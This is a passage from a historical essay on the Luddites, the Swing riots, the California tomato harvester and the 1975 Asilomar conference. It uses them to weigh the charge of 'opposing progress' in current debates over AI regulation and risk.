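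Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. To find where threshing machines had spread, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6 percent of those with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent of those with one. After allowing for population, occupations and distance from the first riot, each additional machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

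Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. To get around this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with a lot of clay had been no calmer than others before 1830, but they had fewer machines and, once the Swing riots began, fewer riots. Using only the differences in machinery that could be explained by soil, they estimated that one extra machine caused about 6.5 more riots.

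That estimate is too large because the newspapers never advertised most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement. If newspapers advertised about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine's effect would be closer to 0.7 of a riot. That is still more than twice the average for a parish, and it is good evidence that the machines helped cause the unrest.

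The riots had other causes besides the machines. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other jobs. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land where the poor had grazed animals. Caprettini and Voth consider these last results tentative. Griffin adds that some machines had been running for decades before anybody attacked them, and that the crowds also demanded higher wages and better poor relief. A bad harvest and high unemployment seem to have made the machines intolerable.

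The courts responded even more harshly than they had to the Luddites, with 19 executions and 505 people transported to Australia. Yet the rioters got more of what they wanted. In many districts, threshing machines did not return to general use until about 1840. Hobsbawm thought this the most effective machine-breaking of all, though he couldn't say how much of the delay was due to the laborers and how much to farmers who had never liked the machines.

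### From a name to an insult

The workers who signed themselves Ludd were proud of the name. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the movement, told NPR that prosecutors portrayed the Luddites as backward from the start. Some of their sympathizers also thought they were wrong about machinery. William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the day, published "A Letter to the Luddites" in 1816, arguing that employers who saved money on wages would spend it on labor elsewhere. By 1831 he had changed his mind, at least about threshing machines.

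The replies that critics of AI hear today, that the technology is inevitable and that they oppose progress, were both in use by the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1852, skilled engineers in Britain were in a dispute with employers who had begun to put unskilled men and boys on their machines. *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* (Goedecke, 2026) quotes *The Times*, which, without using the word "Luddite", told the engineers that theirs was merely the cry of the handloom weavers, "a cry against inevitable and irresistible laws".

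In his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures*, the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" because they had never tried to understand the Industrial Revolution, much less accept it. The Luddites had objected to losing their income, whereas Snow was talking about comfortable people who disapproved of factories from a distance. He argued that industrialization was the only hope of the poor, and noted that in every country where they had the chance, poor people had left the land for the factories as fast as the factories could take them. This is a fair answer to writers who sneer at electricity and running water, but Snow also helped make "Luddite" a name for an attitude rather than for people with a specific grievance.

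Twenty-five years later, the novelist Thomas Pynchon answered him in the *New York Times Book Review* with an essay called "Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?" He pointed out that the stocking frame dated from 1589, so the men who smashed it were hardly panicking over a new machine. He thought they were angry about the concentration of capital in the machines and about how many people each one put out of work. Pynchon expected the next great challenge to come when research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged.

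By 1990 some people were calling themselves Luddites. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" that year. She wrote that neo-Luddites were not against technology as such, but she proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering, television and computer technologies. Kirkpatrick Sale, the author of *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), promoted the cause by smashing a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage. Sale also bet Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, $1,000 that industrial society would have collapsed by 2020 through economic ruin, environmental disaster and war between rich and poor. The editor both men had chosen as judge ruled for Kelly.

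Binfield recommends Sale's history only with caution, because Sale reinterpreted the Luddites as general opponents of technology. The radical paper *Fifth Estate* had gone further in the 1970s with *Who Killed Ned Ludd?*, which presents the Luddites as a deep challenge to industrial capitalism whose "secret history" both the left and the right had suppressed. Writers like these accepted the same caricature as people who used "Luddite" as an insult, but thought being a Luddite was a good thing.

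In *Against Technology* (2006), Steven Jones argued that the Luddite who opposes technology in general is largely a creation of later literature and politics. The historical Luddites were skilled workers who used complicated tools every day, and they had no concept of "technology" as a single force to be for or against. By the time ITIF gave its Luddite Award to the people who warned about AI, the word could be applied to Elon Musk, whose companies build cars and rockets.

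### Reclaiming the name

Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) did the most to revive the Luddites' reputation. He argues that they hated how employers used machines to cut pay and replace skilled workers, not the machines themselves. Hobsbawm and Randall had found something similar, but Merchant's book reached many more people, at a time when Hollywood writers were on strike partly over AI.

By 2026 the name was fashionable. Northeastern's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* had declared a "Hot Luddite Summer". NPR describes a series of events in New York without social media, called the Summer of Ludd, and clubs of students who have given up smartphones. Others apply the history directly to AI. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) defines a Luddite as someone who refuses to let companies decide alone,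 or together with the government, how to deploy a new technology. It recommends that journalists stop repeating corporate claims that AI is inevitable and that legislators restrict how employers monitor and replace workers.

These are reasonable proposals, but the definition is much broader than the history. Many of the croppers and weavers would have recognized the complaint about who decides, but they would have been puzzled to see a teenager with a flip phone called a Luddite. Sympathetic writers also get details of the history wrong. NPR describes Nottingham workers smashing power looms, which were the target in Lancashire, and the Northeastern article puts the Luddites in the wrong century.

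More seriously, admirers leave out the violence or hurry past it. The Brookings commentary mentions that protesters received death sentences but not that some of them had murdered Horsfall on his way home from market. Luddites also burned a mill with crowds in the street, robbed houses for weapons and threatened to kill informers. Their defenders can fairly answer that workers had tried legal means first. In 1808, soldiers shot two weavers dead at a mass meeting in Manchester, and a petition for protection in the cloth trades, reportedly with over 130,000 signatures, had no effect. This makes the anger easy to understand but does not excuse the murder, which didn't work either. By Binfield's account, the Yorkshire movement began to fail after the defeat at Rawfolds and Horsfall's killing.

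Goedecke, a software engineer, makes a different objection in a footnote. He accuses the Luddites of a kind of proto-fascism because he thinks they idealized a mythical past and resented unskilled immigrants and women for taking their jobs. He is partly right about women. Some knitters broke standard frames because women were working them, and letters to Lancashire mill owners also complained about women workers. These men were defending a privileged position as well as a living wage. The evidence about immigrants is weaker. London silk weavers had rioted against cheap immigrant labor in 1736, but Thompson counted Irish workers among the participants in Lancashire in 1812. The Luddites' allies also included campaigners for a wider vote, so "proto-fascism" describes the movement poorly.

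The main argument of Goedecke's essay is about hypocrisy. He writes that software engineers have spent their careers automating the work of typists, travel agents and bookkeepers, so they resemble the mechanics who built the power looms more than the weavers who lost their work to them. He may be right that some engineers deserve little sympathy, but a hypocrite can still be correct about what automation does, and most of the people whom AI may replace have never written code.

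Binfield thinks that anyone who uses the name outside its historical setting, whether as an insult or with pride, shows ignorance of how particular that setting was. It is probably too late to persuade people to stop, but his point is still useful because any lesson drawn from the Luddites should be consistent with the details of their history.

### Comparing the Luddites with critics of AI

People who reject worries about jobs by saying that the Luddites were wrong need to say what the Luddites were wrong about. The croppers and weavers correctly predicted that machines would destroy their livelihoods. A prediction that everyone would be poorer in 1900 would have been wrong, but few of them were looking that far ahead. The long-run gains are a strong argument against banning useful machines forever, but not against wage protection, retraining or pensions for the people who lose out in the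 meantime. The knitters were asking for much of this in their own terms.

No one can assume that the gains from new machines will reach workers on their own. In the textile industry, within about forty years, machines displaced spinners, who quickly found new work, and weavers, who mostly did not. A summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's paper from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which the two direct, applies this history to AI. They expect workers to share in the benefits if companies use AI to create new tasks for people, and to lose if companies use it mainly to replace them. They think workers will need bargaining power even in the better case. The nineteenth-century recovery came from new kinds of work that people could still do better than machines. Ricardo wrote in 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that labor does, "there would be no demand for labor". That has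 not happened yet, so the Luddites' history can't show how it would turn out.

The history also gives little reason for fatalism. Riots by cloth workers in Wiltshire in 1802 held back shearing frames there for several years, and the Swing riots delayed threshing machines for about a decade. Workers suffered terribly for these delays and gained no lasting control over the machines. Opponents of AI have peaceful options that the Luddites lacked. In June 2026, for example, New York moved closer to a law that would pause the construction of new data centers.

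The comparison with the Luddites is least relevant to warnings about loss of control or biological weapons. The Luddites' dispute was over who would bear the losses from machines that did what their buyers wanted, not over whether a machine might deceive its owner or help a stranger start an epidemic. Wages recovered after 1840, and the croppers were right about their trade, but neither fact is evidence about whether an AI system will do what its developers intend.

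## The charge of opposing progress, taken as an argument

The Luddites' record shows that workers sometimes have reason to fear machines, but people who call a critic of AI a Luddite usually mean more than that such fears are baseless. The charge of opposing progress tends to combine four claims: that critics are ignorant, frightened or self-interested; that past alarms about technology were mostly false, so this one probably is too; that critics ignore what society loses by delay; and that progress is one thing, which a society must accept or reject as a whole. The claims about false alarms and delay deserve testing because, unlike the claim about motives, they bear on whether a danger is real.

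### The critic's motives

A month after ITIF gave its Luddite Award to the people who had warned about AI, ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the label ad hominem. It accepted that some alarms, such as those about vaccines, are bogus, but argued that the honest response is to point out their errors. It then suggested that ITIF wanted to please the technology companies that fund it, and said that its president had made no substantive contribution to science. Those comments are also ad hominem, and they do not show whether ITIF was right about AI.

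The label is also weak evidence of a person's attitude to technology. The year before ITIF labeled Elon Musk a Luddite, it gave its main Luddite award to the state governments that stopped his company, Tesla, from selling electric cars directly to customers.

Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) gives a more careful account of why people resist new technology. Juma, a Harvard professor of international development, studied nearly 600 years of disputes over technology. He concluded that arguments about health, morals or the environment are often legitimate but also conceal economic worries. Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, reviewed the book favorably on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2016) and quoted Juma's view that "much of the concern is driven by perception of loss" and not necessarily by evidence of it. This may well explain why people speak up, but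 a dairy farmer who attacked margarine to protect his income could still have been right that it was unhealthy, which could only be determined by studying margarine.

As with claims of inevitability, a suspect motive is a reason to ask for evidence, whether the speaker is an AI company or a campaign group that uses frightening forecasts to raise money. The suspicion is no longer useful once the evidence is public.

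### Have most alarms been false?

People often argue that AI is safe because past fears proved unfounded. Yann LeCun, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, as algon33 notes in *the doomers were right*. The blogger Scott Alexander complains on Astral Codex Ten that very smart people keep citing one disaster that didn't happen as proof that none will. He is right that one example doesn't prove this, though a long list would carry some weight if it were fairly chosen. algon33's examples of supposedly foolish fears include the fear that machines would put textile workers out of work, as they did to the croppers and the handloom weavers.

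Juma's book contains the best evidence of groundless resistance. Thierer reports that the American dairy industry persuaded five states to require that imitation butter be pink, and that other states required ominous black packaging. In a World Economic Forum article, *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), Juma wrote that Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have weakened religious leaders. These campaigns harmed consumers and readers, and the people behind them were mainly defending their own position.

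But most of Juma's nine cases, which include electricity, refrigeration and recorded music, are technologies that were widely adopted. A historian who chose leaded gasoline, which poisoned people for decades after scientists warned about it in the 1920s, would leave readers with a different impression. It is also hard to tell which of the fears were false. According to *Change's Challengers* in Issues in Science and Technology, the early objections to coffee came from authorities who disliked coffeehouses because they were secular spaces where people of all classes could talk. The authorities were wrong to object, but they were right about how people used coffeehouses.

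In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested critics' claim that the precautionary principle produces a great deal of needless regulation. The principle holds that governments should be willing to act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged examples of needless regulation, and found 88. They then compared each allegation with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization, or with journal articles where no such review existed. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the danger was not there.

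The full list appears in Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. Their verdicts were:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
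| The skeptics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The four false alarms were the warning labels on saccharin, a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. The summary of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* concluded that precautionary actions "certainly do not lead to excessive false alarms".

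That is much too confident. The strict definition suits a study of regulation, but it excludes any scare that regulators resisted, and people who argue from precedent are usually thinking of public scares. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was baseless and led British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but the study does not count it as a false alarm. It is one of 11 alarms in its category. Not all of them were false, since the category also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If all 11 of those alarms and all 32 disputed ones had been false, false alarms would make up 47 of the 88, or 53 percent, instead of 5 percent.

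The count of real risks is also open to challenge. Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The researchers' list of real risks includes the flavoring monosodium glutamate, which American food regulators consider generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently but remain confident that false alarms are few.

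Even a perfect classification of these 88 cases would not show how often warnings come true. Most of the cases came from a few books by authors who were collecting overreactions. These authors leave out warnings that everybody now accepts, which makes false alarms look more common than they are. They also miss scares that people have forgotten, which has the opposite effect. The agency's case studies overrepresent true warnings, because the editors mostly chose ones that governments had ignored. To find the share of all warnings that come true, a researcher would have to list every warning from some period, regardless of how it turned out.

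Of the warnings about technology made in the United States between 1948 and 1971, those from scientists at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizens' groups. This is a reason to listen to Bengio and Russell's warnings about AI, although LeCun is equally distinguished and disagrees with them.

### Warnings that are probably false

Even if most alarms are false, a sensible government might still act on some of them, as the swine flu case shows. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the program after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December,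 107 cases and six deaths had been reported. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, $135 million was worth spending as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 2 to 3.5 percent. If it could have prevented only half, the threshold was 4 to 7 percent. These figures ignore the side effects and the lawsuits, but they show that an official who thought the alarm was probably false could reasonably have gone ahead. The program's real weakness was that its planners never seriously debated one advisory committee member's cheaper suggestion, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic.

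The same reasoning applies to AI. The median researcher in Grace's survey put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Someone who accepts that figure thinks AI probably won't destroy humanity, but still has excellent reason to heed the warning.

False alarms such as those over saccharin and swine flu are poor guides to the risk of human extinction. People survive ordinary mistakes and can count them, but nobody would be left to record that a warning of extinction had come true. The record of such warnings would therefore look equally reassuring whether the past dangers had been tiny or large.

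Nuclear war is a less extreme case because some people would probably survive to record it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how a false warning of attack could lead one side to raise its readiness, and how the other side would notice and do the same, which would seem to confirm the warning. The United States and the Soviet Union survived every such incident. But if there had been 20, each with a 5 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of surviving them all would still have been 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. A long run without war therefore shows that the danger was not overwhelming each time, but the risk could still have been either negligible or serious.

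This reply is easy to abuse. Anyone can protect a prediction from the historical record by making the predicted harm so severe that a single failure would be final, and then insist that even a tiny probability justifies any precaution. Adam Oliver of the London School of Economics gives a related explanation for the government response to a later swine flu outbreak, which may have been excessive. He argues that people dislike uncertainty and, when they can't avoid it, give too much weight to a slight chance of the worst outcome. Accelerationists could argue the same way, claiming that a pause would leave humanity without the AI it needs to stop some future plague and demanding full speed however unlikely the plague. The point about survival removes one objection to a warning but gives no reason to believe it. A person who says AI could kill everyone still has to explain how, and what evidence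 would change her mind.

### What delay costs

Thierer argues that a society that bases its policies on worst-case fears will lose "many best-case scenarios". Defenders of precaution need not reject this argument. Kaivanto (2025), an economist at Lancaster University, compares the precautionary principle with its rival, the innovation principle, which interest groups invoke against AI regulation. He argues that the two are compatible in their weak forms. In those forms, both require governments to consider the harm of wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it.

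Germany's reactor closures were probably a mistake of the first kind. Hansen and Tickner think such mistakes tend to do less harm because people can catch over-regulation quickly, but one of their own cases suggests otherwise. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies found problems in animals that had eaten irradiated food, and they approved no new uses until the 1980s, more than a decade later. By one estimate, food poisoning was costing the country up to $5.3 billion a year. Irradiation would have prevented only some of those illnesses, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the same ones. Mistaken bans are also hard to detect because nobody can name the people an uninvented drug would have saved, whereas patients usually know which drug made them ill.

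About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, then by a rough calculation, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points, which is 6 million divided by 8 billion.

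Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that a pause would do nothing to prevent it, should therefore treat the harm from delay as decisive. Someone who accepts a risk of 5 percent and thinks a year of safety research would reduce it to 4.9 percent should favor the delay. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for waiting, and other disasters that AI might avert, which would weaken it. It also applies only to a general delay, since a rule about how employers use AI to screen job applicants, for example, would not slow medical progress.

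### Hirschman's three objections

The economist Albert Hirschman studied arguments of this type in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of reform had repeatedly used three of them since the French Revolution. Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric* quotes his definitions. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses, the futility thesis is that it will fail to "make a dent", and the jeopardy thesis is that it will do too much harm because it endangers something already achieved.

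Opponents of AI regulation use all three. Mechanize's claim that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever anyone chooses is a futility argument. Amodei's 2023 warning that an American pause would hand power to adversaries was a perversity argument, since the pause was meant to make people safer. President Trump's September 2026 promise not to "hinder or stifle the Growth" of the AI industry (quoted in Lind 2026, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*) was a jeopardy argument, since it treated the industry's success as an achievement that rules might endanger.

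The New York Review of Books describes the three objections as mechanical and often wrong, but Hirschman did not think they were always wrong. In a later article for The American Prospect, he told reformers to take them seriously and look for the real dangers in their own proposals, but not to overdo it. When American officials considered deducting child support from absent fathers' wages, someone circulated a long list of ways the plan could backfire. Fathers might press for abortions, for instance, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman pointed out that imagining such reactions gives very little idea of how common they will be. Much the same is true of lists of ways AI rules might help China.

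While writing the book, Hirschman noticed that progressives made similar arguments. They claimed that disaster would follow unless people adopted their reform at once, that the reform would strengthen every earlier achievement, or that history was on their side. Critics of AI make these claims too. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, predicts disaster. California legislators who wanted safety rules for the largest models named their 2024 bill the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which implies that safety and innovation do not conflict. Blumenthal made the claim about history when he told a hearing that regulation was certain.

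Hirschman thought the threat of disaster was the argument reformers could most easily give up, and that they should argue instead that their policies are right and just. That is good advice for someone who wants a shorter working week, but it is little use to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the whole purpose of their proposal is to prevent a disaster. They can still learn from his objection to demanding action regardless of the consequences, since even a justified warning doesn't establish how much harm the remedy would do.

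He was less critical of the claim that good things go together, but he feared that people who see no conflict between their reform and other values will turn against those values when a conflict appears. The European Environment Agency makes such a claim when it argues that precaution stimulates innovation. Hansen and Tickner's evidence includes the national disease surveillance system that followed the swine flu affair, but Congress could have paid for surveillance without vaccinating 40 million people.

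Critics of AI are told that it is inevitable and that they are opposing progress, and Hirschman's description of the argument from history covers both replies. He wrote that progressives present their policy as a wave of the future that it is "futile as well as knavish to oppose". The newspaper column *How to Strangle Democracy While Pretending to Engage in It* (2022) reports that he likened this to the old assurance that God was on one's side, and says the argument is even more common now than when he wrote.

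Opponents of AI regulation borrow an argument from progressives because AI developers are trying to change society. Developers naturally talk like reformers when they defend the technology and like conservatives when they oppose a law. Their critics do the reverse. A person who says that AI will destroy jobs or weaken democracy is using the jeopardy thesis against a new technology. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* objects that Hirschman's theses describe conservatism in general, and that reaction is more specific. In disputes over AI, the people who use the theses are not even reliably conservative.

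### Progress as a single thing

Accusing someone of opposing progress because they oppose a particular use of AI assumes that this use is progress, which the critic usually denies. ACM Ubiquity asks whether supporters of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the Montreal Protocol, are Luddites as well. Both groups opposed technologies that worked, but hardly anyone thinks the world would be more advanced with more nuclear-armed states and a thinner ozone layer.

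The public is also more selective than the charge implies. Juma found that societies tend to reject technologies that replace people's abilities and embrace those that extend them, even expensive and unreliable ones. Some opponents of AI regulation make a similar distinction. Lind argues that "There is no 'one' AI", only a tool with different applications in medicine, commerce and national security, and he wants to rely mainly on existing law in each field. If he is right, a person can consistently favor AI in medicine and oppose it in weapons.

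A better case for treating progress as a package is that general-purpose AI may not divide neatly, because a model that knows enough biology to help design a vaccine may know enough to help make a weapon. But whether developers can separate the two is a technical question, and the answer will differ from one use to another. Thierer's review also cites Virginia Postrel, who divided people into those who welcome open-ended change and those who want a controlled, stable society. On this view, a country that often refuses new technologies will lose the habit of experimenting. That could happen, but in the 1970s Americans developed the personal computer industry even though the United States refused the supersonic airliner and most CFC spray cans.

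Critics of AI can make the same mistake in reverse, by rejecting a group of technologies as a whole. Following Glendinning's neo-Luddite manifesto would have meant giving up hospital scanners along with missile guidance. People who now demand a ban on "AI" without saying which systems they mean are likewise asking others to reject every AI system.

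## How earlier technology disputes decided which concerns counted

Critics usually object to a technology for several reasons, and the people who decide its future consider only some of them. In the disputes over California's tomato harvester, recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops, historians can trace who chose the questions and what happened to the rest. Insults affected which concerns were considered, but guest lists, laws and court rules mattered more.

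### The tomato harvester

In the 1940s, researchers at the University of California began work on a machine that cuts down tomato plants and shakes the fruit loose, and they bred a tougher tomato to withstand it. Few growers used the machine until the end of 1964, when the United States ended the bracero program, which had supplied them with Mexican workers. By 1968, machines harvested about 95 percent of the state's canning tomatoes.

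The political theorist Langdon Winner made the tomato harvester famous in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" By his figures, it saved $5 to $7 a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

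In 1979 lawyers from California Rural Legal Assistance sued the university on behalf of farm workers and others. They complained that it was spending tax money on research that helped a few private interests at the expense of farm workers, small farmers and consumers. The university answered that accepting this argument would mean giving up all research with any practical use. It treated a complaint about who gained from publicly funded research as an attack on all applied research.

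Winner wrote that university research had favored agribusiness for so long that anyone who opposed a machine like the harvester came to seem "antitechnology" or "antiprogress". Leach, who took the harvester as a model for her study of the Senate's AI hearings, goes further, saying that such attitudes kept the workers' losses from getting due consideration. Winner's essay does not establish this, since he quotes nobody using either word and was writing while the case was still in court.

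The workers' concerns did get some official attention. Around the time they sued, Secretary of Agriculture Bob Bergland said the federal government should not pay for research that put farm workers out of work. In 1987 a judge ordered the university to set up a process for considering small farmers when it spent federal research money. An appeals court reversed him in 1989 because it found no such duty in the federal law that provided the money. The judges were interpreting a statute and were not asked to decide whether the pickers deserved anything for their lost jobs.

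The lawsuit also came late. Leach quotes Winner's observation that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before they have invested money in it and formed habits around it. By 1979 machines had been picking nearly the whole crop for a decade, so the plaintiffs could at most have redirected future research.

As early as 1970, the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler estimated that the tomato harvester's benefits were large enough to compensate displaced workers for their lost wages and still leave a high return on the research. The workers received no such compensation. A person could therefore have welcomed the machine and still thought the workers had been cheated, but the word "antitechnology" obscures that position.

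Most of Winner's critics have disputed his wider thesis that machines and structures can themselves embody political relationships, apart from how people use them. His best-known example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had built them low to keep out buses, and therefore the poor and Black New Yorkers who might have taken the bus to the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that the authorities already barred buses from the parkways and that visitors could take other roads. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper argued the same year that an object's political effect depends on how people interpret it.

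Winner's harvester example holds up better against these objections than his bridges example, because he did not claim that anyone had plotted against the pickers. Zielinski, in *Do Tomatoes (Still) Have Politics?*, thinks Winner was too generous and sees more intention behind the harvester, with deep links to racism. The economists Philip Martin and Alan Olmstead defended mechanization in 1985 and thought its opponents had overstated the harm. The figure of 32,000 lost jobs may overstate the harvester's effect, because without braceros or machines, growers might have planted fewer tomatoes or moved production to Mexico, and some of the pickers would have lost their work anyway.

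### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. He described the plan at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) repeats a journalist's account that about eighty people argued over beer until midnight about whether scientists should do such things at all, and that Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards but hardly got a chance to speak.

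Less than four years later, health hazards were almost the whole agenda. In 1974 a committee that Berg led asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international conference could consider the risks, and they complied. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that year, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg also led the organizing committee and had the last word on the guest list. Berg invited about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen reporters could attend if they filed no stories until it ended.

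The Asilomar participants discussed how to stop modified microbes from escaping and making people ill. Their main answer was containment, using secure laboratories and microbes too weak to survive outside them. The organizers left out the ethics of altering human genes. They also left out biological weapons, saying that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered them. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) calls this reason a pretense and says the organizers feared an alarmist overreaction. A statement accompanying the final declaration did mention biological warfare, but only weakly.

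On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group. The signers asked them to extend the moratorium until the public could take part, and doubted that molecular biologists were capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". The signers were themselves bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, and one of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene, so nobody could have attributed their objection to ignorance. By Fredrickson's account, the conference never formally discussed the letter and spent the rest of the morning on scientific presentations. The program had no place for the question of public participation, so no one needed to call the signers Luddites to avoid discussing it.

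On the last day, the participants voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should continue with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped call for the moratorium. The next day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The historian Susan Wright, who has written the fullest critical account, thinks the organizers had to exclude the largest questions. In an email quoted in *Spineless. Again*, Wain-Hobson's post on a campaign group's blog, she calls Asilomar "an inherently political event". She thinks its purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would write voluntary safety controls, and that discussing military, industrial and medical uses would have endangered that decision. Wright also argued in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that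 governments, companies and scientists later settled the dispute by exerting their interests rather than by resolving the technical problems.

Her best evidence is a comparison with Britain. Scientists there had the same data as the Americans, but the British advisory group included trade unionists who spoke for laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. Then worries about international competition took priority, and the two policies converged again.

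Commercial interests were also closer to the research than the Asilomar agenda suggested. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how work that alarmed scientists also encouraged entrepreneurs. In November 1974, three months before the conference, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-cloning technique, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had invented. Both men spoke at Asilomar. The patents eventually earned their universities about $250 million.

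*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) offers a serious defense of the organizers' decision to leave out ethical and legal questions. Berg and Maxine Singer, another organizer, explain that they had little time and considered the uses in question speculative and far from imminent. They add that the strict rules allowed research to continue and that nobody had documented any harm to public health from it in twenty years.

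The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Even on laboratory safety, the participants quarreled until lunch on the last day, and one complained that the organizers had "prostituted" his working group's report. They would have been very unlikely to settle a debate about redesigning human beings in the same time.

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 somewhat supports this defense. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that more than 300 people came and discussed five themes. According to Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, their interests were too varied for one focused discussion like that of 1975. The biologist Richard Roberts, who attended both meetings, missed "a really clear agenda". The participants reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens or AI, but unlike those in 1975, they had no moratorium to lift and so had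 less reason to compromise. They did agree to condemn research into biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organizers had thought too inflammatory to raise.

Berg and Singer's reasons are much weaker for weapons than for human gene editing. The Soviet Union had signed the weapons convention but was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA at the time. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one closed the meeting by saying that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Discussing weapons at the meeting would not have stopped the Soviet program. But Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have told the others how little the convention did to detect violations if he had been there.

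Politicians took up the excluded questions within months. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing it in private. Legislators drafted bills, and several towns debated whether to allow the research. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and appointed a board of residents to study them. After months of testimony, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. Its members, who had started with little knowledge of the science, reached much the same conclusion as the experts.

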